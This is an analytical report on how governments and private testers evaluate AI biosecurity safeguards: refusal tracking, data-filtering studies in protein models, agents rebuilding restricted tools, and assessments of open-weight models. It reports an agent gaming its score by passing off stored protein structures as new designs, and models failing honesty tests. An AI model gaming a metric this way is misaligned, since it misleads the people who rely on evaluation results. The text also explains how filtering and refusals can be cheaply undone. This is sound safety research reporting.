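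Private testers can also compare companies, at least after the models are on sale. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) introduces regular tests of models from ten developers. BioTIER has 542 prompts written by experts. Some are prompts a model should refuse for ordinary users, and others are harmless or borderline. A model needs to do well on both groups, because refusing every prompt would be safe but would make the model useless.

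SecureBio found that safeguards can change a great deal after release:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless or borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Rose from 46% to 74% | Held steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Stayed near 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly |

Anyone who relied on system cards would miss these changes, because the cards describe a model at or just before its release. The changes also show that a safeguard can weaken without an announcement. SecureBio could tell that the changes came from outer layers of protection because the developers' systems were blocking more or fewer requests before the models could answer.

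It is harder to explain why the developers made these changes. Google's tighter blocking could have followed a government warning, an internal test or a published score. Anthropic probably had a reason unrelated to testers' warnings. The company said in its November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false alarms, which inconvenience biologists who pay for the model. This change made the safeguards less strict with harmless questions, and it is Anthropic's latest with both a public explanation and an outside measurement that fits it.

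### Standing with ministers

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and that request changed the release. OpenAI does not link the request to a finding by CAISI. It says only that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. SecureBio can publish a worrying result, but it cannot make such a request on a president's behalf.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for biology and chemistry as well as for hacking, though the public argument over its release was about computer security.

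A developer can also hold a model back for its own reasons. In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). No published case shows a developer delaying or cancelling a model because a government tester found that it helped with a chemical or biological weapon.

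### A record of who found what first

Developers could make this question much easier to answer by publishing the number of weaknesses in each release and who first reported each one, even if they left out every technical detail.

The overlap between testers would be especially useful to know. Suppose that a government team found 20 weaknesses in a model's biological safeguards, a private team working separately found 15, and five were on both lists. Without the government team, the developer would have missed 15 weaknesses, unless its own staff had found them. The small overlap would also suggest that many more remained undiscovered. The government team found a third of the private team's list, so if all weaknesses were equally easy to find, it probably found about a third of the total, which would be about 60. Some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, so the true total would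 probably be higher.

If the two lists were nearly the same, however, the government team would add little beyond confirmation and might do more good by testing a developer that had not invited anyone.

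## What testing achieves when the developer cannot or will not act

SecureBio told OpenAI that GPT-6.2 Astra was failing to refuse some dangerous requests, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version a week later. A developer cannot correct copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If findings protect people only when a developer responds to them, findings about such models should do the least good.

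Testers can download and run open-weight models without asking the developer or, in UK AISI's case, waiting for the White House. But any protection has to be built into the model before its release or put in place outside it.

Most specialised biological AI tools are also open-weight, and they are small enough for others to retrain cheaply. On 26 October 2026, UK AISI announced two studies of ways to protect such tools.

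### Training a model without the dangerous data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two biological models, left out many viral sequences for this reason.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had tried the method on ordinary language models, removing text on biology that could be used for research or harm from the training data. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. Stephen Casper of UK AISI, which worked on the study with Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", according to the University of Oxford (2025).

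Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models of proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. More than half of the team works at UK AISI. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains by guessing hidden letters in these strings, and so learns which changes a protein can tolerate.

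The team trained a widely used design, ESM-2, from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained some models on all the data and others on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

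The models then had to fill in hidden letters, predict how mutations affect a protein, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering made models of the two largest sizes worse at all three tasks for viral proteins and did almost no damage elsewhere. The mutation score measures how well the model's ranking agrees with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table shows how much this score rose between the smallest model and the largest.

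| Proteins | Rise when trained on everything | Rise when trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

As the filtered models increased in size, they gained only about 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but about 99% on other proteins. Filtering therefore had more effect on larger models, which would otherwise have learned more about viruses.

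The effect was uneven, though. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the loss on hidden letters. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse.

The protection was also cheap to undo. When the team trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins, almost all of the lost performance came back. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's knowledge of viruses took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 0.4% of the estimated 5.7 × 10²¹ needed to train it. That estimate uses the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per unit of training data (6 × 3 billion × 315 billion).

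The cost of restoring a model rises with its size. It rose roughly fiftyfold between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, a twentyfold increase in size. If that trend continued, restoring a model another 20 times larger would still cost a few thousand dollars, which might deter a hobbyist but wouldn't stop an organised group.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. *Deep Ignorance* was right that filtering is much harder to undo than trained refusal, which people can remove with far less computing. But Casper's comment made the protection sound more permanent than it was.

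The title of Wei, Siegel and Henderson's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* suggests that researchers outside government had reached a similar view of biological models. UK AISI's study adds a fair comparison by training an unfiltered but otherwise identical version of each model, which let the team measure how much ability the filter had removed and when that ability had fully returned.

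The study has several limits. The team trained each model only once and used a single model design, which handles viral proteins relatively poorly. It also stopped training earlier than the original ESM-2 developers did, which probably made filtering look weaker than it would be in practice. The team tried only one kind of attack, so another that takes fewer resources might exist. The tests measure predictions about proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert those results into a risk of harm.

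One encouraging result was that the models learned little about a family of viruses unless they had seen proteins from that family. Keeping data private could therefore work better than filtering it, because an attacker would have nothing to retrain the model on. This would help mainly with data that scientists have yet to produce or publish, since most of the relevant protein data is already public.

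### Rebuilding a tool from its description

A developer can keep a biological tool on its own computers and decide who may use it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how risky the tool is and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. Restricting access only works if the people the developer turns away can't build the tool themselves.

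For their study *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues at UK AISI and SecureBio asked AI coding agents to rebuild three tools:

- a commercial tool that designs drug-like molecules, which they don't name and whose code is private
- ProteinMPNN, which finds amino acid sequences to fit a given protein shape
- RFdiffusion3, which designs new protein structures, and is the most complex of the three.

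Each agent had 12 hours, one fairly modest chip, the training data and no internet access. It received either the summary of the scientific paper on the tool or the whole paper. With four agents, three tools, two amounts of information and three attempts at each combination, there were 72 scored attempts. The score compares the rebuilt tool with the original on one measure, so 100% means it did equally well. These are the averages for agents that had the whole paper:

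| Agent | Molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Original code, run for 12 hours | Not available | 89% | 0% |

The agent concentrated on the one measure that counted toward its score, which the original developers had no reason to do, so a score above 100% doesn't mean that it built a better tool.

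No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score came from a stored list of known protein structures, which it returned as if they were new designs. Opus 5's best attempts produced structures that almost entirely lacked one of the common building blocks of natural proteins. But the original code also failed when given 12 hours, so the time limit may have made the task impossible. An attacker with a month and better chips might do much better.

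The attempts were cheap, at an average of $13 to $31 each depending on the tool. All 72 together would have cost about $1,500.

Hiding the details of a method gave little protection. On ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with only the summary and 92.2% with the whole paper. They may have remembered some of the details, though, because ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years. A model that checked the agents' records found possible signs of memory in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts. A tool the agents had never seen might be much harder to rebuild from a summary.

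The molecule tool is the best evidence about withheld tools, since its code really is private and only three of the 24 attempts showed signs of memory. Every agent matched it, but it was the simplest tool, and its score counted only how many of the proposed molecules were chemically valid. A valid molecule may have no useful effect. The results show that keeping code private is poor protection for some functions of a simple tool, but they do not establish whether the same is true of a complex one.

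The team also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the task. Such a refusal is a safeguard against people who use closed models to rebuild restricted tools, but Kimi K3 did the work, and anyone can download it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, also raises the concern that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by altering biological tools or building their own.

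The agents had the right training data, which an outsider might lack. Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend further work on controlling data, as the filtering study does.

### Chinese open-weight models

The American centre has tested several open-weight language models from Chinese developers, who had no agreement with it like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. At least one published assessment covers biology, but none appears to test whether a model could help with chemical weapons.

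| Model | Testers and date | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | CAISI, 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship and use |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, November 2025 | Capabilities |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | General capabilities, hacking and safeguards, including biology |
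| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a biology test. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and asked it a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions could therefore look more dangerous than one that gave brief, correct ones. CAISI also didn't publish the questions or say how many there were, though it said its similar hacking test had 30.

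CAISI tested the American models with their outer protections switched on, including classifiers where the developer used them, and the Chinese models without any added protections. This is a fair comparison of what users get, since someone who runs a model at home is unlikely to add a classifier. It does not show whether the Chinese companies did a worse job than the American companies of training their models to refuse.

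CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts in its tests. Someone with their own copy of the model can also remove its refusals. So even if Z.ai had trained it to refuse every question, it would have remained only lightly protected.

A test of what these models can do in biology would therefore be more informative, and the published results give a good reason to run one. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and put several layers of protection around it. By spring 2026, people could download a model of roughly equal general ability without those layers. DeepSeek V4 may be weaker than GPT-5 in the biology relevant to misuse, but CAISI's science questions don't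 show whether it is, because they test general knowledge and reasoning.

Such a delay between closed and open models could also be useful to a government. UK AISI estimates that the best recent open models match closed ones from four to seven months earlier at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If biology follows a similar pattern, a worrying result for a closed model is also a warning that an open one may catch up within a year. Ministers could use that time to tighten DNA screening or prepare treatments, even if no developer responded.

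SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest protections in a handful of closed models. It argues that these protections provide little practical security if equally useful open models will answer the same questions.

A developer can still respond before it releases the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and up to four days before it planned to publish the weights. The testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights.

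The timing is consistent with the assessment having influenced Moonshot, but nothing public connects the two, and Moonshot may have had its own reasons. The case shows that an open-weight developer will sometimes accept a weaker model to limit misuse. If a developer did the same for biology, UK AISI's filtering study suggests that this would provide real protection, but that others could remove it at low cost.

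Governments and customers could act too. A joint House committee report on Chinese models, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that American businesses already use them widely, often in ways that are hard to track. An article in Just Security calls for American testing standards that any model could pass or fail. NIST could write them but could not make them binding. Action by governments or customers might change which model a bank or hospital chooses, but it would do little to stop someone from privately downloading a permissive model.

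### Two requests for comments, two years apart

US AISI took an early interest in specialised models, asking the public in late 2024 for information on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied with *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations*, dated 3 December 2024.

The replies may have helped the institute write the chemical and biological appendix in its January 2025 draft guidance, but no rule or safeguard can be clearly traced to this request.

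In November 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments again. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a draft on how to measure uplift ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term). Common methods would make results easier to compare, which is a proper task for a standards agency. Someone else would still have to decide how much uplift is too much and what to do about it.

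### Safeguard research or more information

UK AISI's October studies are among the closest that either government's testers have come to developing protections for biology themselves. The researchers on the filtering study built protected models from scratch instead of attacking a company's safeguards. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had urged the institute to fund and carry out this kind of research into technical safeguards for biological tools. The results are available to any developer, including those that would never invite government testing.

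The studies didn't give anyone a new safeguard. The researchers withheld their filtered models and code because publishing them would have made the protection easier to undo. Their published findings mostly show weaknesses in two protections that developers already use. These findings are valuable because a developer who trusts a weak safeguard may release something it should have withheld, but they protect people only if someone acts on them. The studies were less than six weeks old in early December, too soon to expect much of a response.

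These studies are therefore better described as information. The sceptics are right that no finding can make a model safer once people have downloaded it. Their case is weaker for the next generation of tools, because developers aren't the only ones who can act. Whoever holds unpublished data on dangerous viruses can limit who trains on it, and a government that pays for the research can make such limits a condition of funding. Britain could start with the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it is helping to fund.
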